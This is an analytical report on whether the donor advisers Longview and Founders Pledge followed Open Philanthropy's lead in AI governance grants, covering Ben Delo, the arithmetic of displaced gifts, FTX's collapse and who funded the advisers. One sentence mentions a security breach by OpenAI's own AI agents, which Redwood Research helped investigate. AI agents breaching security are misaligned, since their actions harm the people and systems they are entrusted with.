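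Of these, the advisers publicly recommended only CSET and GovAI for AI governance before 2023. The Stanford center that housed the existential risks initiative was on the list too, for a separate grant. So the advisers' public choices in AI governance were narrower than Open Philanthropy's. A firm that simply copied Open Philanthropy would have told its clients about the Center for a New American Security, which received four of the 22 grants.

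Many of Open Philanthropy's grants to these places paid for one named scholar's project, such as Neil Thompson's at MIT or Paul Scharre's at the Center for a New American Security, so the advisers did not necessarily ignore a dozen good opportunities. A founder who has just sold a company can't give to a project like that until staff who know the subject have agreed its scope and budget with the scholar. Several institutions could take the money, but the advisers lacked projects ready for an outside donor and people who could design them, so the scarcity was due as much to the advisers as to the field.

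The agreement on CSET is easier to explain. CSET's *Funding Policy* lists the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, the Rockefeller Foundation and the Smith Richardson Foundation as donors of between $200,000 and $499,999 each. None of them belongs to the effective altruism movement, and they presumably decided without Open Philanthropy's advice that a Georgetown think tank run by a former head of an intelligence research agency was worth supporting. The same band includes a donor called Effective Giving. Longview began as Effective Giving UK, but other bodies have used the name, so the money may have come from Longview's clients or from elsewhere. If it came from Longview's clients, Longview supported the AI governance organisation that depended least on small donors.

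A shared outlook best explains the omissions. Neither adviser publicly recommended a group working on bias or surveillance, although there were many such groups and they could have used donations. Open Philanthropy's 2020 list includes the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns on privacy and free speech online, but that was one grant in five years, made in 2016. Both advisers ranked causes by their effect on the long-run future, so leaving out groups like these was consistent with their priorities, and they would have done so without consulting anyone.

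Outside AI, the advisers were more willing to support people and groups with no ties to the movement, such as Tetlock, Slovic and the Council on Strategic Risks, so loyalty to a social circle can't explain the whole list.

### What changed when specialists arrived

By the time Ruhl joined Founders Pledge in November 2021, it had recommended six organisations, all of which Open Philanthropy had already backed. Its only new recommendation between then and the end of 2022 was the Berkeley lab, which Open Philanthropy had not backed. Deference predicts exactly this change. The other two explanations predict it only if Ruhl's background in security gave him a different outlook from the generalists before him, which it probably did to some extent. When the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund opened, Founders Pledge described its focus on international security as "a current specialty", so the direction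 followed from whom it had hired.

One recommendation is weak evidence, and the later evidence is mixed. The fund's largest AI-related grant of 2025 went to the Center for a New American Security, which Open Philanthropy had been funding since 2017. That is one more overlap if grants are compared by organisation, but the grant paid for international talks, which are very different from the work of individual scholars that Open Philanthropy had supported there. As the advisers' staff grew more expert, they became more likely to choose a particular project inside a well-known institution, and a list of grantee names doesn't show that kind of independence.

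Longview's experience was similar. Its nuclear specialist arrived in December 2021, and a year later its public fund chose the Council on Strategic Risks, which had no known grant from Open Philanthropy. Longview had no comparable specialist in AI, and its two AI choices of 2022, CHAI and GovAI, had both been Open Philanthropy grantees for years. Expertise may explain part of the difference, but Open Philanthropy was also doing less in nuclear policy, so an adviser choosing there had fewer chances to overlap with it.

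Deference to Open Philanthropy best explains what Founders Pledge recommended on AI from 2019 to 2021, because Founders Pledge said it was deferring and its choices changed when it could judge for itself. The case that Longview deferred is weaker, because its public choices date from a few months of 2022 and its private ones could look quite different.

### Where an adviser went first or alone

The Berkeley lab is the clearest evidence that Founders Pledge did not merely copy Open Philanthropy, since Founders Pledge provided the money to start it. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which received £1.4 million through Founders Pledge in 2021, may be a better example for AI governance. The EA Forum's list of its funders up to June 2022 includes over $2.8 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $100,000 from the EA Infrastructure Fund, and the centre's own report adds over £1 million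 from a private foundation. Open Philanthropy is not among the funders named. Open Philanthropy's *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience — General Support* records that it did support the centre, apparently later.

If so, a policy institute working on AI received money through an adviser before the field's largest funder supported it. However, Founders Pledge only published its recommendation of the centre in August 2023, so a member may have chosen it in 2021 without being advised to, which is why it is not in the table. Founders Pledge also thanked Jaan Tallinn, who finances most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, as a supporter in its 2022 report, so the centre's two largest known sources of money may not have been entirely separate.

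Whether Tetlock's work counts as an overlap also depends on whether one counts people or projects. Open Philanthropy had funded Tetlock more than four years before Founders Pledge evaluated him. But Founders Pledge's members were among the early funders of the paper on forecasting existential risk. When Ruhl went back to Tetlock in early 2022, he learned that the team had since secured grants from other funders.

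The usual relationship was reversed in nuclear policy, where Open Philanthropy helped pay for Longview's grantmaking in 2022 and so relied on Longview's specialist to find good projects. That year, Founders Pledge's Patient Philanthropy Fund made its first small grant, for a study of what would happen when a major funder withdrew from nuclear security.

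## Whether the advisers brought in new donors and new money

The evidence that the advisers brought in new donors is stronger than the evidence that they brought money to AI governance, and the evidence that they increased the field's total funding is weakest. These are separate questions because someone who gives on an adviser's recommendation may be new to philanthropy and still give nothing to AI governance. If the money does go to AI governance, another funder may respond by giving less, so the total may not rise.

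Longview and Founders Pledge brought in donors before 2023, but public records link only a few million dollars from those donors to AI governance. How much of that money was additional depends on what Open Philanthropy would have done without it, which outsiders can rarely observe. Outsiders can observe this in one case, because a donor dropped out after Open Philanthropy had started to count on his money.

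### Ben Delo

Delo, who made his fortune as a co-founder of BitMEX, met the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, through a childhood friend. MacAskill introduced him to Longview, then called Effective Giving UK. By June 2019 Delo had worked with Longview for more than a year (Gunther, 2019, *Meet Ben Delo*), so he was probably one of its first clients. He had also just signed the Giving Pledge, in which billionaires promise to give away most of their wealth. In his pledge letter, Delo (2019) promised to stay open-minded about which causes were best. Gunther describes him as the first signatory to concentrate on preventing human extinction.

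Delo was already giving by then. He had supported CHAI, joint work on pandemics by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and a project on the effects of nuclear weapons at Decision Research, the non-profit that Paul Slovic founded. The Decision Research gift is probably the support for Slovic that Longview mentioned on its website. Delo also provided seed money for MacAskill's new Forethought Foundation, which promotes academic research on the long-term future, and agreed to fund 80,000 Hours.

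In November 2019 Open Philanthropy announced that it would allocate money from Delo, starting at about $5 million a year. In *Co-funding Partnership with Ben Delo*, Karnofsky (2019), who led Open Philanthropy, credited Effective Giving with initiating the partnership and helping Delo settle on the long-term future as his priority. The sum was large for the time. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* puts total donations to AI safety in 2017 at about $9 million, though Delo's money would also have paid for work on pandemics and on building the effective altruism movement.

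In May 2020 MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's research institute, announced a two-year grant of $7,703,750 from Open Philanthropy, said that $1.46 million of it came from Delo, and thanked Longview as his adviser (MIRI 2020). After Delo faced legal charges, Open Philanthropy ended the partnership before receiving any money from him. It had already told a few grantees that he was paying part of their grants. Moskovitz and Tuna paid for all of those grants instead, and MIRI added a note to its announcement saying that the size of its grant had not changed.

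Delo was a new donor, and Longview deserves part of the credit. Karnofsky called Longview Delo's first contact in the effective altruism community, but in Gunther's account MacAskill came first, and MacAskill could have sent Delo straight to Open Philanthropy. However, Karnofsky also wrote that such partnerships were rare and not a major priority, so Open Philanthropy might not have spent a year helping a newcomer work out what he wanted to achieve.

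Delo's case is a weak example of independent choice. Open Philanthropy would have chosen every grant under the partnership, and Longview had helped set it up that way. Karnofsky's three examples of Open Philanthropy's longtermist grants were CHAI, the Johns Hopkins centre and the Future of Humanity Institute, and Delo had already given directly to all three. He was an early donor to the Forethought Foundation, but its founder had introduced him to his adviser.

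None of Delo's publicly known gifts went to AI governance. He gave to CHAI, but its research was mainly technical. GovAI was still part of the Future of Humanity Institute in 2019, but his gift to the institute was for work on pandemics.

### Smaller donors and founders

According to Giving What We Can, 295 people had given the Longtermism Fund just over $175,000 by December 2022, or about $600 each on average. Delo planned to give $5 million a year, nearly 30 times the fund's total. None of the fund's first grants went to an AI governance organisation.

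It is unclear how many of the 295 donors were new. Giving What We Can's members had already made the Long-Term Future Fund their most popular longtermist option, and a member who moved $600 from that fund to the new one did not increase total giving. The new fund later grew a lot, taking in $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025, according to Longview Philanthropy.

Founders Pledge has a better claim than Longview to have brought in new donors, because many of its members sign the pledge before they know where the money will go. Charities would have received the pledged money anyway, but without advice little of it would have gone to AI governance. Founders Pledge reported that $26 million went to charities it recommended in 2022. That total covers every cause, and Founders Pledge published no separate figure for catastrophic risks before 2023.

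The Berkeley Risk and Security Lab's $1.86 million would be about 7% of the $26 million. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience also received £1.4 million in 2021, and CSET received $17,910 from the giving game. Together, these gifts to policy organisations whose work includes AI come to roughly $3.8 million. Open Philanthropy gave CSET alone more than 25 times that total. Members may have made other gifts that Founders Pledge did not publish.

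Figures in the *ai safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest of the field's funders, suggest a rough upper limit on what Longview directed to AI governance before 2023. Longview's website gave a running total of $89 million at the end of 2025, and Longview moved over $60 million in 2025 alone. If both figures count the same gifts, Longview directed less than $30 million in the seven years to 2024. The amount before 2023 would be smaller, and only part of it would have gone to AI governance. The limit is not firm, because the running total may leave out early gifts such as Delo's.

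### When one gift replaces another

Suppose Open Philanthropy plans to give a policy institute $1 million, and a software founder then gives the institute $200,000 on an adviser's recommendation. Open Philanthropy may still give the full $1 million, or it may reduce its grant because the institute now needs less. If the founder's gift is g and Open Philanthropy cuts its grant by a fraction f of g, the institute gains g(1 − f) and Open Philanthropy has gf left for its next choice.

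| f | Open Philanthropy gives the institute | The institute gains | Open Philanthropy has for its next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000,000 | $200,000 | $0 |
| 0.5 | $900,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 1 | $800,000 | $0 | $200,000 |

The last two columns always add up to $200,000, but the rows differ in who decides where the money goes. At f = 1, the founder has in effect paid for whatever Open Philanthropy funds next.

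AI governance can still gain less than the founder gives, because Open Philanthropy may spend its savings in another field. The founder might also have given something without the adviser. Say $50,000 of the $200,000 gift would have gone to AI governance anyway, so the adviser is responsible for the other $150,000. If f is 0.5, the institute gains $75,000 of that and Open Philanthropy saves $75,000. If Open Philanthropy then spends half of its savings on AI governance and the rest on pandemics, the adviser has added $75,000 + $37,500 = $112,500 to the field.

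Hardly anyone has measured f. The closest anyone has come is with the MIRI grant, where Moskovitz and Tuna would have paid $6.24 million and Delo $1.46 million, but Moskovitz and Tuna paid the full $7.70 million without him. His money would have replaced theirs dollar for dollar, so f was 1. But Open Philanthropy had already announced the grant when the partnership ended, and it may have felt bound to honour the full amount. It might have offered MIRI less if Delo had never been involved.

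For the Berkeley lab, f was probably close to 0 because Open Philanthropy had no grant there to reduce. It would be higher if Open Philanthropy would otherwise have funded the lab later.

### When the large funder caps its share

The arithmetic changes if the large funder refuses to pay more than a certain share of a grantee's budget, or the grantee refuses to accept more. Suppose an institute could use $2 million, other donors have given $600,000, and Open Philanthropy will pay no more than half of the budget. It gives $600,000, and the institute has $1.2 million. If the founder adds $200,000, the other donors' total rises to $800,000, Open Philanthropy can match it, and the institute has $1.6 million. The $200,000 gift has raised the institute's budget by $400,000, so f = −1.

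Matching stops once the institute's budget is full. When other donors have given $1 million and Open Philanthropy has matched it, the institute has all the money it can use, and another $200,000 only replaces Open Philanthropy's money. A gift can add twice its value to the budget or nothing, depending on when it arrives.

If a large funder caps its grants at a share c of an organization's budget, each dollar from other donors lets it add c/(1 − c) dollars. At a cap of 60%, that is $1.50. Open Philanthropy's grants came to roughly 60% of MIRI's expected budget for 2020 and 2021, though MIRI did not describe this as a limit.

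There is little sign that caps mattered much in AI governance before 2023. Open Philanthropy supplied almost 80% of what GovAI received from the three funders whose figures are public, which does not fit well with a strict cap. The evidence that grantees want several funders is mostly recent. Coefficient Giving described this preference in 2025, and Luke Muehlhauser, one of its managing directors, gave it as a reason good organisations can still be short of money. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026), he added that money from other funders is scarcer than Coefficient's.

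Open Philanthropy's matching $200,000 would usually have gone to another project. The exception is when a funder has more money than its staff can assess projects for. Muehlhauser wrote that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually meant that millions of dollars would sit in an account for another year. In that case, matching takes almost nothing from other projects, and for the same reason, freeing some of the funder's money achieves almost nothing, at least for a year or so.

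### The fund's defence and its warning

Townsend and colleagues defended fungible grants at the launch of the Longtermism Fund, and they counted the money freed for other funders as a benefit. In the terms used above, they assumed that a dollar of gf is worth about as much as a dollar of g(1 − f).

That holds if the large funder can spend the freed money well and soon. Open Philanthropy's spending depended partly on staff time, so the dollars that small donors saved it probably would not all have gone straight to other projects. Their other reply, that extra money would help projects just below the funders' standard, became stronger three months later, when the FTX Future Fund collapsed. After that, a gift to an AI organisation was probably less likely to replace someone else's, because one large funder had disappeared and more good projects were short of money.

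Their warning to donors whose values differed from those of Open Philanthropy and Longview follows from the same arithmetic. If f = 1, a donor who wants to fund AI policy may in practice fund the growth of the effective altruism movement, which Karnofsky counted among Open Philanthropy's longtermist grants. A donor who objects to that should look for a grantee that no large funder supports.

It was fair of them to say so at a launch. But the warning was in a long list of questions and answers, and a newcomer who wanted a simple way to support AI safety probably didn't know enough about Open Philanthropy to judge whether the warning applied.

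### The 2023 evaluation

In *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund*, Townsend (2023) evaluated the fund for Giving What We Can, 15 months after he had helped to launch it. He began by declaring a conflict of interest. Giving What We Can and Longview ran the fund together and belonged to the same legal entity, Effective Ventures. Giving What We Can gave up its role in the fund only partway through the evaluation.

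Giving What We Can spent only about ten researcher-days on each organisation it evaluated, including planning and meetings, and its researchers were not specialists in catastrophic risk. They saw Longview's reasoning, in part or in full, for six past grants or investigations, along with some private material on the fund's own grants. They saw only one case in which Longview considered a grant thoroughly and the project went unfunded, so they learned little about how it rejected projects.

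Longview made one grant several years earlier, when several funders wanted to support the same organisation. It calculated its contribution to avoid a standoff in which every funder holds back in the hope that another will pay. A funder who does this is trying to share the cost fairly rather than to be the one who makes the project possible. The organisation later performed at least as well as Longview had forecast.

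In another case, an outside funder referred a project to Longview for the public fund. Longview discussed the arguments for the grant with that funder, consulted two independent experts, and examined the technical details closely.

Townsend concluded that the newly renamed Emerging Challenges Fund was more likely than the Long-Term Future Fund to pay for work that other funders, such as Open Philanthropy or Longview's own major clients, would otherwise have supported. A gift to the Long-Term Future Fund was more likely to support work that would otherwise have gone unfunded. Townsend's team had helped to create Longview's fund and thought well of it, so this finding against it is more persuasive than their praise. They did not estimate how much money the fund displaced.

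When a small gift to the fund displaces another donor's money, that donor can spend the savings elsewhere. A Longview client can put them into Longview's next recommendation, so Longview still advises on where the money goes, whereas Open Philanthropy would decide for itself where its savings go.

Giving What We Can did not count displacement as a fault if the funders coordinated well. It recommended both funds and planned to split its Risks and Resilience Fund equally between them. It had seen plenty of indirect evidence that Longview coordinated with other funders but had not checked any detailed examples.

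### Donors from AI companies in 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that its seven founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) cites an estimate that employees have pledged another $23 billion.

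Little of this money can be donated yet. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and Anthropic's stock market filing describes the founders' pledges as revocable. There is reason for caution even about binding promises, because in Founders Pledge's early years members' share sales had raised only a small part of what they had pledged.

AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) reports that many of Anthropic's founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism. They do not need an adviser to explain why advanced AI might be dangerous, so Longview or Founders Pledge could take little credit for their interest in the subject. The advisers could still influence which organisations they support. Longview was already talking to people like them in February 2025, when it held a session for employees of a technology company, according to its EA Forum post.

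Coefficient Giving now does the same job. In 2019 it considered partnerships like the one with Delo rare. Muehlhauser wrote in May 2026 that it was advising dozens of other AI safety funders, some with billions of dollars to give, while also spending about $1 billion of Good Ventures' money on AI that year. If the new donors mostly follow its advice, the result will resemble the Delo partnership on a much larger scale, with many donors relying on one organisation's judgement. Alexander Berger, its chief executive, has said he does not expect Coefficient Giving to be overwhelmingly dominant.

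Longview is catching up with Coefficient in size. The *ai safety funder bulletin* projects that Longview will direct about $350 million in 2026, based on doubling the growth in its running total in the first half of the year. Coefficient's lead over Longview in AI would then shrink from nearly seven to one in 2025 to about three to one. Founders Pledge is far behind, with a little over $1 million for frontier AI from its catastrophic risks fund in the first half of 2026.

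The new money would also be less varied than one might expect from the number of donors. Tuna and Moskovitz were early investors in Anthropic, and moved their stake to a non-profit in 2025. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' value. Redwood Research, a Coefficient grantee, helped investigate a security breach by OpenAI's own AI agents. A fall in AI shares would leave the donors who support such work with less money at a time when the companies might most need scrutiny.

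An adviser who sets out to be independent also has to work out which of the projects that other funders passed over were bad. 80,000 Hours, whose main funder is Coefficient, warns in its guide to the profession that some were. But if Coefficient is as short of staff as Muehlhauser says, it has not had time to consider many of the others properly.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who has sometimes chosen grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, replied to Muehlhauser by naming five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million. Another commenter, Julia Wise, pointed out that Coefficient had funded almost all of them, most within the past year. Muehlhauser explained that organisations like these can have room for more money because they want other funders, or because his staff have not had time to look at them again. If an adviser recommended those five to Anthropic's employees,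 almost all of the recommendations would overlap with Coefficient's grantees, but the adviser might still be making decisions that Coefficient had no time to make.

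## Who paid for the advisers' own work

Longview and Founders Pledge both advise for free, so other people's donations pay their researchers. If most of that money came from Open Philanthropy, the advisers would have a reason to view its grantees favorably. Before 2023, Open Philanthropy gave Founders Pledge general support. It gave Longview much less, none of it as general support. Longview's largest known backer in 2022, the year it made its public AI choices, was the FTX Future Fund.

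### Longview and the FTX Future Fund

In July 2022 the EA Forum listed $15 million from the Future Fund and $500,000 from Open Philanthropy as funding for Longview. The $15 million was about 9% of the $160 million that the Future Fund had awarded by September, according to *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022).

Longview probably meant to give most of the $15 million away. In January 2022 it had become a project of Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruist organisations. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2022) puts Longview's income at £12.5 million for its first six months there and its spending at £6.9 million. Effective Ventures employed an average of 92 people that year across all its projects, at a total cost of £5.7 million. Longview's small team can't have accounted for much of the £6.9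 million, so most of it must have gone on other things, most likely grants.

Longview Philanthropy (2022) announced one of those grants, $1.6 million for the Council on Strategic Risks, in its post on nuclear security. Effective Ventures' accounts show £1.2 million going to the council that year, about the same amount. Open Philanthropy had no known grant to the council, so including this gift lowers the share of the advisers' publicly known grant money before 2023 that went to organisations Open Philanthropy had clearly backed first, from 8% to about 5%.

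Some of Longview's 2022 grants may therefore have used money from a funder that was already active in the field. Even if Longview chose those grants well and independently, they would not have brought in a new donor.

Kahn also noticed that Longview's website listed as advisers two people from the Future Fund, which awarded the money. They were Nick Beckstead, the fund's chief executive, and William MacAskill, one of its advisers. Both men were also trustees of Effective Ventures, the charity that housed Longview.

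The Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024) examined the trustees' links to FTX and found no evidence of unmanaged conflicts over FTX money. It also found that people could not always tell whether the two trustees were acting for the charity or for the FTX Foundation, and that the charity did not require new trustees to disclose potential conflicts until October 2022. Because the inquiry was about the charity's governance, it does not establish whether the Future Fund influenced Longview's recommendations.

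### After FTX collapsed

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The Future Fund's leaders resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to honour many of its grants.

Longview may never have received all of its $15 million. According to Effective Ventures' *EV updates*, the group's British and American charities repaid $26.8 million, everything they had received from FTX in 2022. The American charity accounted for $22.5 million of this. In *Habryka's quick takes*, a commenter who had read the court filing said this money had been mostly for Longview and the Centre for Effective Altruism, with about $4 million for three other projects.

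That leaves roughly $18.5 million for Longview and the Centre for Effective Altruism. If they also received all of the British charity's $4.2 million, their total was at most about $22.8 million. The Future Fund had awarded them $28.9 million, so at least $6 million never reached them, unless it came through a route other than Effective Ventures. If the Centre for Effective Altruism received its full $13.9 million, Longview received between $4.6 million and $8.9 million.

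The clearest damage was to Longview's nuclear programme. Longview had started it partly because the MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about half of philanthropic money for nuclear security, was leaving the field. In spring 2022 Longview told job applicants that the programme might make grants of up to $10 million initially. In December it added a note that the budget was "to be determined as we seek new funders". The timing suggests that much of the $10 million had depended on FTX, though Longview did not say so. The public fund's first grants, chosen that month, were not affected because they used small donors' money.

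Habryka guessed that Open Philanthropy was paying for the American charity's settlement. Effective Ventures said only that the money either came from FTX originally or was used with the donor's support. If Habryka was right, Open Philanthropy covered another crypto donor's missing money, as Moskovitz and Tuna had done with Delo's.

Effective Ventures announced in December 2023 that its projects would become independent. Longview is now an American charity with a British subsidiary, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Organizational Structure*.

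### Open Philanthropy's grants to Longview

Open Philanthropy lists grants to Longview totalling about $22.3 million. The copy of the list that gives the amounts has no dates. Other records date several of the grants, and those appear on the list from newest to oldest, so the others were probably made between the dates of the grants listed around them.

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | $500,000 over two years | Carl Robichaud's nuclear security grantmaking |
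| November 2022 | $60,000 | A meeting on far-UVC light, which can kill germs in the air |
| Probably between late 2022 and 2023 | $179,557 in three grants | Support for two researchers, and early work on a film |
| 2023 | $165,000 | A second far-UVC meeting |
| Probably 2023 | $770,076 | AI policy work with the OECD |
| From November 2023 | $4,020,258 in four grants | Operating costs |
| Probably 2024 | $595,426 in two grants | Free public research and education on giving |
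| October 2024 | $15,961,273 | Operating costs |

Good Ventures' *Longview Philanthropy — General Support (2023)* (2023) dates the first block of operating support to December 2023, but one of Open Philanthropy's descriptions mentions support in November 2023. Open Philanthropy revised both operating grants upwards after first publishing them. About 90% of its money for Longview went to operating costs, and it gave all of that operating money after the choices this report assesses.

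By the end of 2022, Open Philanthropy had given Longview between $560,000 and about $740,000. The published grants offer little support for the claim in *Doing EA Better* that Longview began with Open Philanthropy's money or grew on it. The first grant came about four years after Longview was founded, and the Future Fund's award was 30 times larger.

One of the early grants was connected to a later recommendation. Longterm Wiki's *Longview Philanthropy — Far-UVC Event (2022)* records that Kevin Esvelt and David Sliney hosted the November 2022 meeting. A month later, Longview's public fund chose SecureBio, which Esvelt leads, for a grant that was also $60,000. Open Philanthropy had already been funding his research, so all three knew each other. The field is small, and it would be odd if an adviser on pandemics had never worked with Esvelt.

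Longview also had a looser connection to Open Philanthropy through Effective Ventures, whose main sources of income that year were individual donors and Open Philanthropy. GovAI had become a project of Effective Ventures in late 2021, so when Longview named it as a likely grantee in August 2022, both were part of the same charity. That might have made Longview more inclined to name GovAI, or more reluctant to fund it. GovAI also had little need of the money. By June 2022 it had received £5.6 million through Effective Ventures and spent only £0.7 million, which is probably enough to explain why the public fund left it out.

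### Who paid for Founders Pledge

Founders Pledge disclosed its grants from Open Philanthropy beside the recommendations that drew on Open Philanthropy's research. A $1.5 million grant in December 2020 was for general support, so Founders Pledge could spend it as it liked, including on the researchers who chose what to recommend. The grant was more than twice the most that Open Philanthropy could have given Longview before 2023. If Open Philanthropy's money influenced either adviser's choices in those years, it more likely influenced Founders Pledge's.

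Other money came through Effective Ventures. Its accounts for the year to June 2022 list £963,301 for Founders Pledge and another £209,784 under the charity's old legal name, Founders for Good, without giving the purpose. Some of this may have been public donations to Founders Pledge's climate fund, made through a website that Effective Ventures ran, rather than money for Founders Pledge's own costs. A further £111,239 was for its Patient Philanthropy Fund. Jaan Tallinn also supported Founders Pledge, so it did not depend on Open Philanthropy alone.

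### The case that money influences advice

An adviser that charges no fees has to keep its donors happy. Suppose it costs $2 million a year to run, and one funder pays 60% of that. If criticising one of the funder's favourite grantees raised the chance of losing that support by five percentage points, the expected cost would be $60,000. If the funder paid only 10%, it would be $10,000. Staff who know what the funder thinks can avoid the subject without being told to.

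A funder also chooses whom to support. Open Philanthropy described its operating grants to Longview as a way of growing the community of people focused on global catastrophic risks, so it presumably looked for advisers who shared that goal. An adviser chosen for its outlook would usually agree with its funder even without pressure. That would be no better for a client who wanted a second opinion, but ending the funding would not help, because the adviser would have agreed with the funder before receiving any money.

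### Longview's reply

Longview says on its website that "Donors cannot direct or approve our grant evaluations or choice of focus areas." Giving What We Can goes further and says Longview's independent vetting makes grantees less reliant on a few funders. On this view, Open Philanthropy pays Longview for independent judgment, including disagreement when necessary, as a company pays an auditor.

The statement comes from Longview Philanthropy's current website, so it does not establish what the rule was in 2022, when the chief executive of its largest known backer was listed as a Longview adviser. Banning donors from approving evaluations also prevents them only from vetoing recommendations; a grantmaker may still wonder how a funder will react.

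The same page rules out donations from frontier AI companies, their founders and board members, and foundations they control. Longview evidently thinks that some money is a problem even with a ban on donor control. Open Philanthropy does not sell AI, and the rule does not mention investors, but Tuna and Moskovitz were early investors in Anthropic.

The EA Forum now lists Martin and Tom Crowley, Likith Govindaiah, Justin Rockefeller, Rafael Albert and several private donors as backers of Longview, alongside Open Philanthropy. How well they protect Longview against losing Open Philanthropy's funding depends on their share of the budget. Donors who together paid a tenth of the costs, for example, could not keep it going alone.

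### What would tell the two apart

A lack of specialist staff explains both advisers' reliance on Open Philanthropy better than its funding does. If the funding had caused that reliance, they should have moved closer to Open Philanthropy after the money arrived. But Longview helped Delo set up his partnership with Open Philanthropy in 2019, more than two years before Longview's own first recorded grant from Open Philanthropy. Founders Pledge was recommending CHAI well over a year before receiving general support from Open Philanthropy, and made its most independent choice, the Berkeley lab, afterwards.

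This is only weak evidence, because an adviser hoping for a grant has much the same reason to be agreeable as one that already has it. Founders Pledge also disclosed several grants, so some may have come before its first recommendations.

The accounts contain one more possible sign of independence. Effective Ventures paid the OECD £357,094 in the year to June 2022, probably about a year before Open Philanthropy funded Longview's AI policy project there. If the payment came from Longview, then Longview was supporting the OECD's work with someone else's money before Open Philanthropy funded the project. But the payment could have come from another project at Effective Ventures, and it may have had nothing to do with AI.

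Longview's later record is hard to interpret for a different reason. After Open Philanthropy began paying Longview's operating costs, Longview's public fund supported the six European groups working on the AI Act's code. These grants don't show that Longview was independent, because Open Philanthropy wants other donors to fund groups like these and Longview risked nothing by choosing them.

A better test would be a case where an adviser recommended a project that Open Philanthropy had turned down, or warned a client against an Open Philanthropy grantee, and then had its own funding renewed. No such case is publicly known. Longview's reports to clients include the best argument against each grant, so one of them could contain such a disagreement. Giving What We Can's 2023 evaluation covered too few unfunded projects to provide this test.
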